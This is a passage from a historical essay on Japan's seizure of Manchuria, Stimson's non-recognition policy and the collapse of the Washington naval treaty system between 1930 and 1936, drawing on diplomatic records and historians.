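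*Mr. X and the Pacific*, a study of George Kennan, a diplomat who admired the memorandum, summarizes MacMurray's argument. The Washington treaties had created a framework for co-operation that also bound China, which had promised, for example, not to discriminate among foreign governments and businesses seeking economic rights. MacMurray thought the Chinese broke their commitments and the United States would not press them to comply because Americans were sentimental about China. In his account, Japan repeatedly asked the other powers to help hold China to its obligations and used force only after they refused.

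MacMurray wrote that the Chinese had been "willful in their scorn of their legal obligations" and treated any concession as weakness. He wanted the United States to "write down" its interest in China and recognise Japan as the more important country, though he did not expect Japan to be grateful and warned against abandoning China abruptly. He predicted that the United States would end up at war with Japan if it opposed Japanese domination of China.

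Historians still argue about the memorandum. It is persuasive that the powers had stopped co-operating, since each had made its own terms with the Nationalists well before 1931. Shidehara Kijūrō, who had represented Japan at Washington and was now foreign minister, could point to few gains from ten years of working with the Americans and British when critics at home challenged him.

MacMurray's account of China's obligations is weaker. The Nine-Power Treaty did not commit China to keep the old tariff and the foreign courts forever. China had waited more than three years for a conference on even a small surtax, and the conference had then failed, so the Chinese had good reason to conclude that they would get nothing by waiting.

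The officers who seized Manchuria had opposed Shidehara's policy from the start, and some of their colleagues had murdered Zhang Zuolin while the Nationalists were still negotiating. The claim that Japan turned to force when diplomacy failed therefore fits them less well than it fits Shidehara. Even if China had clearly breached the Nine-Power Treaty, Japan would have been entitled only to discuss the matter with the other parties, because the treaty gave no one the right to occupy territory in response.

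MacMurray also had a personal stake, because his superiors had overruled him when he urged a firmer line from Beijing, and he had to sign the 1928 tariff treaty himself. He held the Chinese in contempt and described them as if they had a single character, so he is a poor guide to their motives.

### From Mukden to Geneva

On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army set off a bomb on the South Manchuria Railway just north of Mukden (now Shenyang). It did so little damage that a train crossed the spot soon afterwards. The army blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked their nearby barracks and took the city by morning.

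Zhang Xueliang was in Beijing, where he had spent the evening at the British legation. He heard that the Japanese had killed at least eighty of his soldiers, and he ordered the rest to put away their weapons and not to retaliate, according to Nish's *Lytton Commission in Manchuria, 1931–1932*. The Foreign Ministry in Tokyo told the Americans that the affair was a minor clash over a damaged section of track, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for 1931. The same day, Wellington Koo was already suggesting that the United States might open discussions under the Nine-Power Treaty.

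The Japanese cabinet had not ordered the attack and decided the next day to keep it from spreading, but the army went on anyway. On 21 September the Japanese commander in Korea sent troops across the border without the emperor's sanction, and the following day the cabinet accepted the move and funded it. Throughout the autumn, Japanese diplomats told the League of Nations that the troops were withdrawing, while the troops occupied more towns. Newman points out that nearly all Japan's leaders wanted to secure its position in Manchuria and that they disagreed about means and timing. This helps to explain why the civilian leaders never reversed a conquest they had not authorised.

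The League's Council asked Japan to withdraw, but Japan's vote against a deadline in October prevented a unanimous decision. On 10 December the Council agreed to send a commission of inquiry. Shidehara and the rest of the cabinet left office a few days later.

Zhang's government had moved to Jinzhou, near the Great Wall. In late December Forbes, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported an "emphatic verbal assurance" that Japan would not attack regular Chinese troops unless they were marauding. He added that the Japanese were reporting a remarkable increase in bandit raids. The Kwantung Army entered Jinzhou on 3 January 1932.

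The fighting then spread to Shanghai, where a Chinese boycott was hurting Japanese trade. After a crowd attacked five Japanese on 18 January, the Japanese consul general demanded an apology, compensation and an end to the boycott organisations. The mayor accepted these demands on 28 January. According to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for 1932, there was evidence that the Japanese navy attacked the Chapei district nine hours after Japan received his acceptance. Chinese troops fought back until early March. The League's commission later put the killed, wounded and missing at 24,000, according to Papers Past's *Manchurian Dispute*.

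While foreign governments were watching Shanghai, a Japanese-sponsored council of Chinese officials declared Manchuria independent on 18 February. American diplomats in Mukden thought the Japanese were hurrying because the commission was on its way. The new state, Manchukuo, came into being on 1 March, with Puyi, the last emperor of China, as its chief executive. Naval officers assassinated Japan's prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May, and his successor recognised Manchukuo on 15 September.

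The commission, under the British peer Lord Lytton, had signed its report eleven days earlier. It found that the Japanese operations on the night of 18 September were not legitimate self-defence, though it accepted that officers on the spot might have believed they were acting in self-defence. It also concluded that Manchukuo did not come from a genuine independence movement. GPOS's *After the Enquiry* notes that the commission also gave weight to Japan's large investments in the region's railways, mines and industry. The commission recommended self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with protection for Japanese interests.

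On 24 February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report based on these findings by 42 votes to 1, with only Japan voting against it. The Assembly called for Japanese troops to withdraw and for a committee to help the two sides negotiate, which it would invite the United States and the Soviet Union to join. It also told members not to recognise Manchukuo, according to Papers Past's *Japanese Reply*. Japan's delegates walked out, and on 27 March Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the League, though it remained a party to the naval treaty.

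### The treaties and Japan's defence

Five agreements might have applied to the seizure of Manchuria.

| Agreement | Relevant promise | Application to Manchuria |
|---|---|---|
| Four-Power Treaty | To respect one another's Pacific islands, and to confer over disputes or threats involving them | None |
| Five-Power Treaty | To observe the naval limits and the fortifications freeze | None |
| Nine-Power Treaty | To respect China's territory, and to communicate if a party thought the treaty was involved | Direct |
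| Pact of Paris | To renounce war and settle disputes peacefully | Direct, but with no procedure for a breach |
| League Covenant | To respect members' territory, with sanctions possible against a member that went to war in breach of it | Direct, but the United States was not a member |

The Four-Power Treaty covered only islands, and China was not a party, so a dispute between China and Japan on the mainland did not trigger the joint conference the treaty provided for. Japan could therefore conquer Manchuria, a territory larger than France and Germany together, without breaking the treaty that had replaced its alliance with Britain.

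The Nine-Power Treaty applied directly to Japan's seizure of Manchuria. Japan had promised in Article I to respect China's territory and administration, and its army had removed the Chinese administration from three provinces. But Article VII required the other parties only to communicate with each other if one of them asked.

Japan first argued that its army had acted to protect the railway and Japanese residents. The Lytton commission rejected this claim for the night of 18 September, although it did not know for certain who had planted the bomb. The argument was even weaker for later operations, such as the occupation of Harbin the following February, some 300 miles north of the damaged track at Mukden.

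Japan also argued that China had no government capable of keeping order. In January 1932 it told Washington that treaties about China had to take account of conditions there, and that the signatories of 1922 had not foreseen such disorder. In February it told the League that it could not regard China as an "organised people". But all nine governments knew when they signed the treaty that regional armies ruled much of the country. The powers had also promised to let China develop an effective government, which implied that it did not yet have one.

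Japan's cleverer argument was that Manchuria had become independent. Japan had promised to respect China's territory, but not to prevent the inhabitants from seceding, so if they had freely founded Manchukuo, Japan had broken no promise by recognising it. The commission found, however, that the state could not have come into being without Japanese troops and officials.

Japanese officials made inconsistent statements about the Nine-Power Treaty. In mid-January 1932 Tokyo assured Britain that it had no territorial ambitions in Manchuria and would respect the treaty, according to the Wairarapa Daily Times' *China and Japan* (1932). On 8 February a Foreign Ministry spokesman proposed removing Chinese troops from zones around the main commercial cities. He admitted that this was contrary to the treaty, but said ten years' trial had proved the treaty ineffective.

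### Non-recognition

Stimson hoped at first that Shidehara and the other moderates would regain control of the army, and he avoided pressing Japan in ways that might weaken them. Newman, who used Stimson's diaries, concludes that Stimson's friendship with Japanese leaders delayed his change of policy, and that several events rather than a single one eventually caused it. Stimson also had some sympathy for Japan's complaints. Shackford (1946), in *Stimson in 1931 opposed war with Japanese*, reported from newly opened documents that Stimson thought Chinese "aggravation" was partly to blame.

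During the autumn of 1931 Stimson left the lead to the League. He promised to reinforce its work independently, and mentioned the Nine-Power Treaty only as something the United States might invoke later. After Jinzhou fell, he acted alone, sending identical notes to Japan and China on 7 January 1932. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Forbes)*, he wrote that the United States would not "admit the legality of any situation de facto" or recognise any agreement between the two countries that impaired American treaty rights, including those concerning China's integrity and the Open Door. It also would not recognise any situation brought about by means contrary to the Pact of Paris.

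Stimson went further than the American note of 1915 on the Twenty-One Demands by objecting to the use of force itself. He addressed China as well as Japan because a Chinese government might sign away Manchuria under pressure, as the Beijing government had signed the 1915 treaties.

The note required nothing further of the United States. Japan could keep its troops in Manchuria, run the railways and collect taxes there, and American companies could still trade with Japan. Stimson was denying Japan a secure legal title and hoped this would matter when the two countries eventually negotiated. Within four days, the British Foreign Office had left him isolated by declining to send a note of its own and saying publicly that it relied on Japan's assurances about the Open Door.

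### The declaration Britain did not sign

The attack on Shanghai gave Stimson another chance to act with Britain, which had far more money and many more citizens there than in Manchuria. On 2 February the United States, Britain and France, with Italy's support, offered Japan and China a five-point plan to stop the fighting. The Japanese foreign minister personally accepted four of the points. He refused the fifth, which called for negotiations on all disputes between the two countries with neutral observers present. Japan would accept foreign help over Shanghai, but not in talks about Manchuria.

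On 11 February Stimson telephoned John Simon, the British foreign secretary, and proposed a joint declaration under the Nine-Power Treaty. His draft of the next day, printed in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (1932), cited Article VII as its basis. It described more than forty Japanese warships at Shanghai and the bombing of crowded districts. The signatories would deny that the treaty was ineffective, insist on taking part in any negotiations that affected it, and refuse to recognise changes made in breach of it.

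Simon seemed interested but wanted to act with the League. On 16 February Ray Atherton, the American chargé in London, telephoned to say that the mood there had changed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* gives three reasons for Stimson's anger. The Foreign Office had dropped a separate protest about Shanghai that Stimson thought Simon had accepted the day before. It wanted the declaration to cover Shanghai but not Manchuria. Atherton also had the impression that Britain would join only if all the signatories did.

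Stimson replied that this last condition would give any one of them a veto. If he left out Manchuria, the press would conclude that the United States had given it up. He said of Britain, "I think she has let us down."

Atherton had stressed that he was giving his own interpretation, and Simon was still sending suggestions for the text. The British had not abandoned non-recognition either, and that evening they joined the other members of the League's Council in telling Japan that League members ought not to recognise changes made in disregard of the Covenant. Britain preferred to act through the League because it could share the risk with other members, while a declaration with the United States would have made both countries Japan's main opponents.

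Stimson then gave way on the wording. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* (1932), he told Atherton on 18 February that he had revised the draft to "conform entirely" to Simon's suggestions. But he asked Atherton to hold it until the situation made it "apt and desirable", and nobody delivered it. A day earlier, Forbes had reported from Tokyo, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Forbes) to the Secretary of State*, that his British, French, Italian and German colleagues all thought further protests would be useless and might do harm.

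When Stimson proposed joint action, Simon raised conditions and delayed. Stimson met most of the conditions, then stopped pressing him. The simple account, in which Simon refused, is therefore unfair to him. Both men knew that a declaration would annoy Japan, and neither had decided what to do if Japan ignored it.

### The letter to Borah

Stimson could issue a public letter without a British signature. On 23 February he wrote to William Borah, who had voted against the Four-Power Treaty ten years earlier and now chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The letter formally answered Borah's question about whether the Nine-Power Treaty had become ineffective or needed changing. Stimson had the text telegraphed to Shanghai and Tokyo for release to the press, and the telegram appears in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Consul General at Shanghai (Cunningham)*.

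Much of the letter repeats the draft declaration. Stimson again called the treaty a "covenant of self-denial", and he answered Japan's argument about disorder by pointing out that the signatories had expected China's progress to be slow. He left out the warships and the bombing and avoided saying which country was to blame. He no longer invoked Article VII, so the letter did not oblige Japan to discuss anything.

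He added an argument that was not in the draft of 12 February. The Washington treaties, he wrote, were "interrelated and interdependent", and disregarding one would disturb the balance of the whole. The United States had given up a commanding lead in battleship construction and left Guam and the Philippines without further fortifications. Its willingness to do so was "predicated upon, among other things," the pledges about China. He therefore argued that nobody could discuss changing those pledges without also considering the other promises.

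Stimson was warning Japan that if it claimed to be free of the Nine-Power Treaty, the United States might claim to be free of the naval limits. He cited the two American concessions that mattered most to the Japanese navy. The text of the naval treaty did not make any of its terms depend on China, so Stimson was trying to link the two treaties after the fact.

Stimson's warning had large gaps. He wrote about "modifying or abrogating" the China pledges, which, read literally, covered a Japanese request for revision but not the conquest, in which Japan had broken the pledges without asking anyone to change them. He set no deadline for withdrawal and did not mention sanctions. He also did not say that the United States considered itself released from its own treaty commitments or that it would build any ships. Near the end, he wrote that his government saw no reason to abandon the principles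 in the treaties.

Stimson's threat to repudiate the naval treaty was difficult to carry out. His case against Japan was that governments must keep their treaties even when conditions change. If he had repudiated this one because conditions had changed, he would have adopted Japan's argument. He would also have freed Japan from the treaty's limits, and it could have built more battleships and a base on Formosa.

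No power could lawfully end the naval treaty until almost five years after the letter, and Japan could have blocked any change at a conference called under Article XXI. The ban on new battleships still applied, because the 1930 London treaty had extended it to 1936.

The United States could have built other ships without breaking any treaty. In 1932 it had little more than half the aircraft carrier tonnage that the Washington treaty allowed, and Congress did not authorise a fleet up to the full limits until 1934. Japanese officers could see this gap, which made an American threat to exceed the limits hard to believe. The Navy did keep its Atlantic ships in the Pacific after exercises near Hawaii early in 1932, a step that cost little and that Japan was bound to notice.

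President Herbert Hoover was trying to reduce navies further at the time. The World Disarmament Conference had opened in Geneva on 2 February. In June, four months after his government had hinted that it might build more battleships, Hoover proposed cutting battleship tonnage by a third, which would have meant scrapping some existing American ships. Stimson thanked Simon warmly for Britain's "sympathetic discussion" of the plan, according to Papers Past's *Britain Appreciative*.

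Stimson later wrote that he had several audiences in mind, including the Chinese, the British, the League and the American public. Anthony Eden, a junior minister, was asked in the House of Commons on 2 March whether Britain would do anything about the letter, and replied, "No further action is contemplated at present" (Hansard, 1932). Stimson had some success on 11 March, when the League's Assembly, with Simon's support, resolved that members should not recognise changes made in breach of the Covenant or the Pact of Paris, but Japan stayed in Manchuria until 1945.

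### Why the response was weak

The Depression made governments reluctant to interrupt trade. The U.S. State Department's *Mukden Incident* notes that there was little support for economic sanctions. Sanctions might have hurt Japan. The United States bought more than a third of its exports, mainly silk, and a banker at J. P. Morgan told the State Department in January 1932 that Japan could not raise a loan in New York. But American cotton growers needed Japanese customers, and cutting off trade would have put more people out of work in both countries. Britain was in even worse trouble. It abandoned the gold standard three days after the explosion at Mukden, and sailors of its Atlantic Fleet had refused duty over pay cuts the week before.

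Hoover ruled out sanctions because he believed they would lead to war; economic weakness alone had not ruled them out. According to Wikiwand's *Stimson Doctrine*, he made his opposition clear to Stimson, who was more willing to consider them. In May 1932, while Stimson was away, Under Secretary William Castle announced with Hoover's approval that the United States would not take part in a boycott. Stimson had wanted to keep Japan uncertain about whether it would, and Castle's statement removed much of the pressure that Stimson's letter had created.

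Hoover's fear was reasonable. In January the American assistant military attaché in China had reported that he believed Japan's General Staff would not hesitate to fight the United States if it blocked their plans. Hoover also saw no American interest in Manchuria worth a war, and most voters would have agreed with him.

British caution better explains why the joint declaration failed than why there were no sanctions. Britain could not expect American help if Japan retaliated against Hong Kong or Shanghai, and after the Senate's reservations of 1922, no treaty entitled it to any. The British chiefs of staff warned in early 1932 that the country's Far Eastern possessions were badly exposed, and in March the cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule.

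The tonnage caps had helped to create that exposure. By the planners' rule of thumb, the American battle fleet would have reached Manila weaker than Japan's. The British and American fleets together, with a ceiling of 1,050,000 tons against Japan's 315,000, would have had about 1.7 times Japan's strength there by the same rule. But Britain could not have sent every battleship to the Pacific, and its base at Singapore would not be ready until 1938. The ratio therefore gave Stimson a strong reason to want British support, but it also gave Britain a strong reason to avoid a quarrel in which it might have to supply the ships.

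It is much less clear that larger navies would have saved Manchuria. Congress had shown no wish to fortify Guam before the freeze, and the administration had not built all the ships the treaties allowed. Newman lists four obstacles to American intervention: the United States was outside the League, the other powers did not want to get involved, the public was isolationist, and Hoover feared another world war. None of these came from the naval treaty. Hoover could have taken a greater risk with a stronger fleet, but he had already ruled out a trade boycott, which he could have begun without battleships.

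## How the naval limits ended, 1930 to 1936

Japan's naval officers were already arguing with one another over cruiser limits when the army attacked Mukden. The 1922 treaty had limited the size of cruisers but not their number.

Japan had made good use of that gap. The historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, writes that Japan led the world in designing heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns, and that its navy intended them as "substitutes" for battleships. The five naval powers met in London in January 1930 to limit smaller warships, including the cruisers that Japanese officers had relied on to make up for the 60 per cent ratio.

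### The London treaty and the right of command

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi was cutting the budget and wanted a treaty. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, his cabinet resolved on 26 November 1929 to ask for 70 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and in the smaller classes as a whole, and to keep Japan's 78,000 tons of submarines. The Americans objected strongly, and Japan gave way on heavy cruisers. The delegates signed on 22 April 1930.

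| Class | United States (tons) | British Empire (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan's total allowance was only about 1,300 tons short of 70 per cent of the American total. The United States also agreed to finish the last three of its eighteen heavy cruisers slowly, which would keep Japan close to 70 per cent in that class for most of the treaty's term. But Japan had already built or started all twelve of the heavy cruisers it was allowed, and it had to give up about a third of its submarine tonnage.

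The treaty also extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936. The three navies retired nine old capital ships between them, leaving fifteen each for the United States and Britain and nine for Japan. They reached these numbers about five years earlier than scheduled under the 1922 treaty.

Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval general staff, tried to stop the treaty and took his objections to the emperor in 1930. He was not related to Katō Tomosaburō, who had accepted the ratio in 1921 and died in 1923. Katō Kanji had also been at Washington, as the delegation's senior naval expert. Costlow quotes an account of him shouting in tears that "war with America starts now" on the day Japan accepted 60 per cent.

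His supporters turned the dispute into a constitutional one. The constitution of 1889 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and a separate article let him fix their size in peacetime. Hamaguchi treated the fleet's size as a question for ministers, but the general staff claimed that it was part of supreme command, on which officers advised the emperor. If the staff was right, no cabinet could accept a naval limit that the admirals opposed.

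The Seiyūkai, the main opposition party, whose leaders included the future prime minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, took up the charge against the government. The court's senior statesmen and public opinion supported Hamaguchi, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October. The navy then demanded 500 million yen for new ships and aircraft to make up for its losses, and argued with the government in public before accepting less. Six weeks after ratification, a right-wing gunman shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station. Hamaguchi died the following August.

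### The purge, and the spring of 1934

Hamaguchi had won with the help of admirals who thought a treaty was safer than an arms race. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions favoring / opposing the conclusion* shows that the navy minister, his deputy, and two senior admirals, Saitō Makoto and Okada Keisuke, supported the treaty. Within four years, their supporters had lost control of the navy. Prince Fushimi, a relative of the emperor, became chief of the naval staff in 1932, and the staff gained more authority over the size of the fleet the next year.

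Ōsumi Mineo, the navy minister, then forced many of the treaty's supporters into retirement. Wikiwand's *Treaty Faction* dates the retirements to 1933 and 1934 and lists among the officers Hori Teikichi, a close associate of Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. The article is a thin source and does not explain how much each officer's views had to do with his removal. But most of the officers who had defended the limits in 1930 were gone by the time the government had to decide whether to renew them.

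Saitō and Okada did better in politics, serving in turn as prime minister from May 1932 to March 1936. Okada had supported the 1930 treaty, but his cabinet still ended the Washington treaty.

Meanwhile the United States had begun to build. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt set aside $238 million of unemployment relief for warships, according to *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944). In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised a navy up to the full treaty limits and the replacement of ships as they wore out. David Walsh, who chaired the Senate's naval committee when he wrote the history, points out that Congress still had to vote the money.

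The act stayed within the treaty limits, but it threatened Japan's relative position. While the Americans built little, Japan's naval strength relative to theirs was well above the treaty ratio. Once the Americans built everything the treaties allowed, Japan would have only the 60 or 70 per cent of American strength that the treaties set.

Three weeks after Roosevelt signed the act, Amau Eiji, the spokesman of the Japanese Foreign Ministry, told reporters on 17 April that Japan had a special responsibility for peace in East Asia and would oppose foreign loans, aircraft and military advisers for China if they threatened that peace. This position was hard to reconcile with the Nine-Power Treaty. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, replied on 28 April that governments could change treaties only by agreed procedures. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State Regarding a Conversation*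 (1934) records that the Japanese ambassador, Saito Hirosi, brought Hull an answer on 19 May and began by thanking him for the friendly spirit of his note.

### The common upper limit

The 1930 treaty required the powers to hold another conference in 1935. Britain and the United States held preliminary talks in London in June and July 1934, and Japan joined them in October. The Spectator's *The Naval Outlook* (1934) reported in August that Japan wanted to keep political questions out of the conference. The magazine thought this impossible, because the powers had reached the technical agreements of 1921 only by making political ones at the same time. It also thought that, after Manchuria, Japan had "all too good reason" to want political questions excluded.

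Matsudaira Tsuneo, the ambassador in London, and Rear Admiral Yamamoto presented Japan's proposal that all the powers accept the same maximum for their navies, which the Japanese called a common upper limit, and abolish or sharply reduce the most aggressive types of warship. Norman Davis, the chief American negotiator, later described the choice as replacing 5-5-3 with either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. Applied to the 1922 ceilings for capital ships, 5-5-5 would have let Japan add 210,000 tons, or six of the largest permitted ships. Under 3-3-3, Britain and the United States would each have had to scrap that amount.

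Matsudaira told John Simon, still British foreign secretary, that Japan would never build up to the limit, but that agreement on parity in principle would make a tremendous difference at home. Katō Tomosaburō had also asked for something to show the Japanese public in 1921, but he had settled for less than parity, with an unfortified Guam and Japan keeping the *Mutsu*.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), which records a meeting on 23 November, gives Simon's account of pressing Matsudaira on the rest of the 1922 settlement. Simon had told Matsudaira that Japan's plan went far beyond a change in tonnage and would end "the whole system on which Pacific peace had been built up". Matsudaira answered that Japan would probably favour keeping a freeze on fortifications. He also brought a message from Hirota Kōki, the foreign minister, that Japan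 was ready to continue the Four-Power Treaty. Simon wanted a promise not to end that treaty while a new naval agreement lasted, and Matsudaira thought the message covered this.

Japan was therefore willing to keep the political agreement on the islands and probably the ban on bases, both of which suited it, while ending the ratio. The record does not show Simon asking about the Nine-Power Treaty, which Japan had broken.

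At the same meeting, the Americans wanted to stop the talks and send the Japanese home "with nothing in their pockets", because they thought any concession would let the Japanese military claim a victory. The British wanted to keep talking. Robert Craigie, the Foreign Office's naval negotiator, thought an open Anglo-American front would weaken the moderates in Tokyo, and that many people in Britain would blame their own government if the talks broke down. Davis joked that Japan had already weakened the Washington settlement, and Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, joked in reply that it was already finished.

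On 6 December Davis made the American case publicly at a lunch for journalists. In the speech, quoted in Time's *Words of Warning*, he said the issue was whether to continue or upset the "equilibrium" of the Washington treaties, and that upsetting it would lead to insecurity and "costly competition". Amau replied from Tokyo that no Japanese government could last a day if it compromised on the decision to end the treaty.

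### Notice

The London talks adjourned on 19 December. The Privy Council in Tokyo passed its resolution on ending the treaty the same day, according to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records' *Abolition notification of the Naval arms limitation treaty signed in Washington* (1934).

Japan had tried to avoid acting alone. In November Matsudaira asked Simon whether Japan really had to end the treaty single-handed, but Simon refused to join in. Davis heard that Matsudaira had also sounded out the French. The note Ambassador Saito delivered with the formal notice, printed as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, expresses regret that no other power would give notice jointly. It calls the treaty "inadmissible" because of the ratio, denies any intention of naval "aggrandisement", and does not mention China.

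Saito delivered the notice on 29 December 1934. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, expressed regret but conceded that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Davis had advised him to be mild. In a telegram the day before, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis argued against punishing Japan for something it had a legal right to do. He wrote that Japan's illegal act had been violating the Nine-Power Treaty, "but we are not dealing with that aspect of the Pacific problem now".

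The chief American negotiator was deliberately keeping the two treaties apart, although Stimson had called them interdependent less than three years earlier.

Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, thought Japan would come back with a compromise. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), he reported that the army and navy were taking about 47 per cent of a budget of 2.19 billion yen, and that the national debt was approaching a full year's national income. He thought Japan could hardly afford to match the United States and would realise this once the Americans had built to their limits. He assessed Japan's finances correctly but misjudged what the navy would do.

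### The walkout and the new treaty

The full conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*, which set out Hull's instructions to the American delegates, ruled out parity for Japan or any increase in its ratio. The delegates could agree to continue the freeze on fortifications if the treaty kept the ratio, but otherwise had to ask Washington first. If the British again suggested political co-operation in the Far East, they were to repeat that a formal agreement was "out of the question".

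This left little to trade. In 1921 Hughes had answered Katō's request for a better ratio by offering a Pacific treaty and a freeze, but neither offer was new in 1935. On 6 January 1936 Craigie did suggest a non-aggression pact among the United States, Britain and Japan, according to the U.S. State Department's list of papers for that year. The Americans did not take it up. The Japanese were also divided. The Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936) cites a Tokyo newspaper's report that the Foreign Ministry wanted to continue the talks and the navy wanted to break them off early.

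On 15 January, Davis rejected the common upper limit in a statement printed as *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. He argued that equal navies would not make countries equally secure, because some had longer coasts, more distant possessions and more to defend. An equal fleet would give a great superiority to a country that geography already protected. Admiral Nagano Osami then led the Japanese delegation out. *Japan Withdraws*, in Papers Past, quotes a Japanese spokesman as saying that Japan did not want a building race but that American construction up to the treaty limits caused "uneasiness".

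The remaining powers negotiated a weaker treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed on 25 March. It limited the size of ships and guns and required governments to tell one another what they were building, but it did not limit the total size of each fleet. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that the treaty's flexibility might help it last.

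### The last link

The freeze on Pacific fortifications was due to end with the tonnage limits on 31 December 1936. Britain proposed renewing it as a separate agreement, and in the autumn American officials met to decide on a reply.

Pell's record of the meeting shows that they distrusted the proposal partly because the British had changed their reasons. In February Craigie had told Davis that Britain wanted the freeze to resist pressure to fortify Hong Kong. Now it wanted an amended freeze that would let it modernise the defences there. Davis also suspected that talks would lead to a three-power non-aggression pact, which would constrain Britain and the United States while Japan dealt with the Soviet Union.

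His main objection was that the freeze had been part of a larger settlement. He had told Craigie that it was "merely a link in a chain", and that Japan had broken the chain in three or four places. He now added that at Washington the United States had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability and had got extreme instability instead. Dooman, who had found the minutes of Katō's talks with Hughes, agreed that the United States should not make the same concession again for nothing. The others agreed too, and decided to tell the British that they could not discuss the idea.

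This is the best American evidence that officials judged one part of the 1922 bargain by what had happened to the rest. But it concerns the freeze, not the tonnage limits, and the officials were speaking after Japan had left the naval conference. Davis cited that departure when he explained why renewal made no sense. He did not say that Manchuria alone would have been reason enough, and Hull's instructions of the previous year suggest it would not have been, since they accepted the freeze if Japan kept the ratio.

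### What the three navies built

The capital-ship limits held until the 1922 treaty expired. While it was in force, Britain, the United States and Japan laid down no battleships except the two new ships it allowed Britain. Britain laid down two more on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and the United States and Japan followed that autumn.

Japan technically kept to the battleship limits while preparing for their end. In October 1934, as Yamamoto was arriving in London, the naval staff asked its designers for a battleship with 18-inch guns, two inches larger than the treaty permitted. The design became the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons. The next month, Matsudaira told Simon that Japan could hardly accept limits on the size of ships without limits on their numbers, because it might need the freedom to choose which types to build. He may not have known about the design, but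 it gave the navy an obvious reason to keep that freedom.

Japan followed the limits on cruisers less closely. Several of its heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a tenth or more, and it understated the size of later ones. These breaches made its ships better than it admitted but did not increase their number.

After Japan's walkout, the three governments continued to administer the 1930 treaty. The State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists their 1936 correspondence about keeping extra ships under two of the treaty's articles. One of them, Article 21, let a government exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country not bound by those limits threatened it. The government had to notify the others, who could then expand in proportion.

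The United States built far below its limits for most of the period. Walsh counts eleven American warships laid down or funded between the Washington conference and 1929, against 125 for Japan, 74 for Britain, 119 for France and 82 for Italy. These totals exaggerate the neglect, because a submarine counts the same as a cruiser and the Americans already had a large fleet of destroyers from the war. But Walsh notes that almost all those destroyers would be over age by the end of 1936. Congress did not authorise a fleet above the old treaty strength until May 1938, when 28 senators and 100 representatives still voted against it.

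### Manchuria and the other causes

Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty three years and three months after the explosion at Mukden, and the caps bound it for two more years. The delay is weak evidence that Manchuria had little to do with the decision. Under Article XXIII the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936, and ending it then required two years' notice. Japan gave notice two days before that deadline, but a government that had decided in 1931 to leave would have gained nothing by giving it earlier.

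The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength in both 1921 and 1929, but by 1934 it wanted equality. The conquest of Manchuria was the largest event between the last two demands, and it could have influenced the change.

One explanation for Japan's demand for parity is that its navy now had more reason to expect American interference. Japan had taken Chinese territory, Stimson had hinted that the United States might reconsider its naval concessions, and Amau had warned foreigners away from China. American planners assumed that a fleet lost strength as it sailed farther. By their rule, an American fleet that equalled Japan's when it left Hawaii would have reached Manila with about half of Japan's strength, compared with 87 per cent under the old ratio. Parity would have been very valuable to a government that meant to keep the Americans out of China.

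But the Japanese navy had planned to hold the Americans off since before the Washington conference, so Manchuria strengthened a motive it already had. Grew also believed that Japan based its naval policy on the assumption that the United States would never build to treaty strength. A navy that believed this had less reason to fear American intervention. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) similarly concludes that Japanese naval leaders of the 1930s thought American wealth mattered little if American politicians would not spend it on ships, and saw an opportunity to break out of the limits.

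Japan's break with the League of Nations over Manchuria may also have made it easier to leave the naval treaty. In 1921 Uchida Kōsai had told the Privy Council that Japan must not be isolated. As foreign minister again in 1933, he took Japan out of the League, and the other powers imposed no sanctions. Having accepted that much isolation, the government may have found it easier to accept a little more. Still, Matsudaira's search for another power to give notice with Japan shows that Tokyo cared how leaving would look, and no Japanese statement on the naval treaty cites the withdrawal from the League as a precedent.

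The third possibility is that Britain and the United States refused parity because Japan had broken its word over China. The Spectator argued this, writing that uncertainty about Japan's political intentions did more than any other factor to make the two governments reluctant to grant parity. Davis also cited "the situation in the Far East, in Europe and in Africa" when he rejected the common upper limit.

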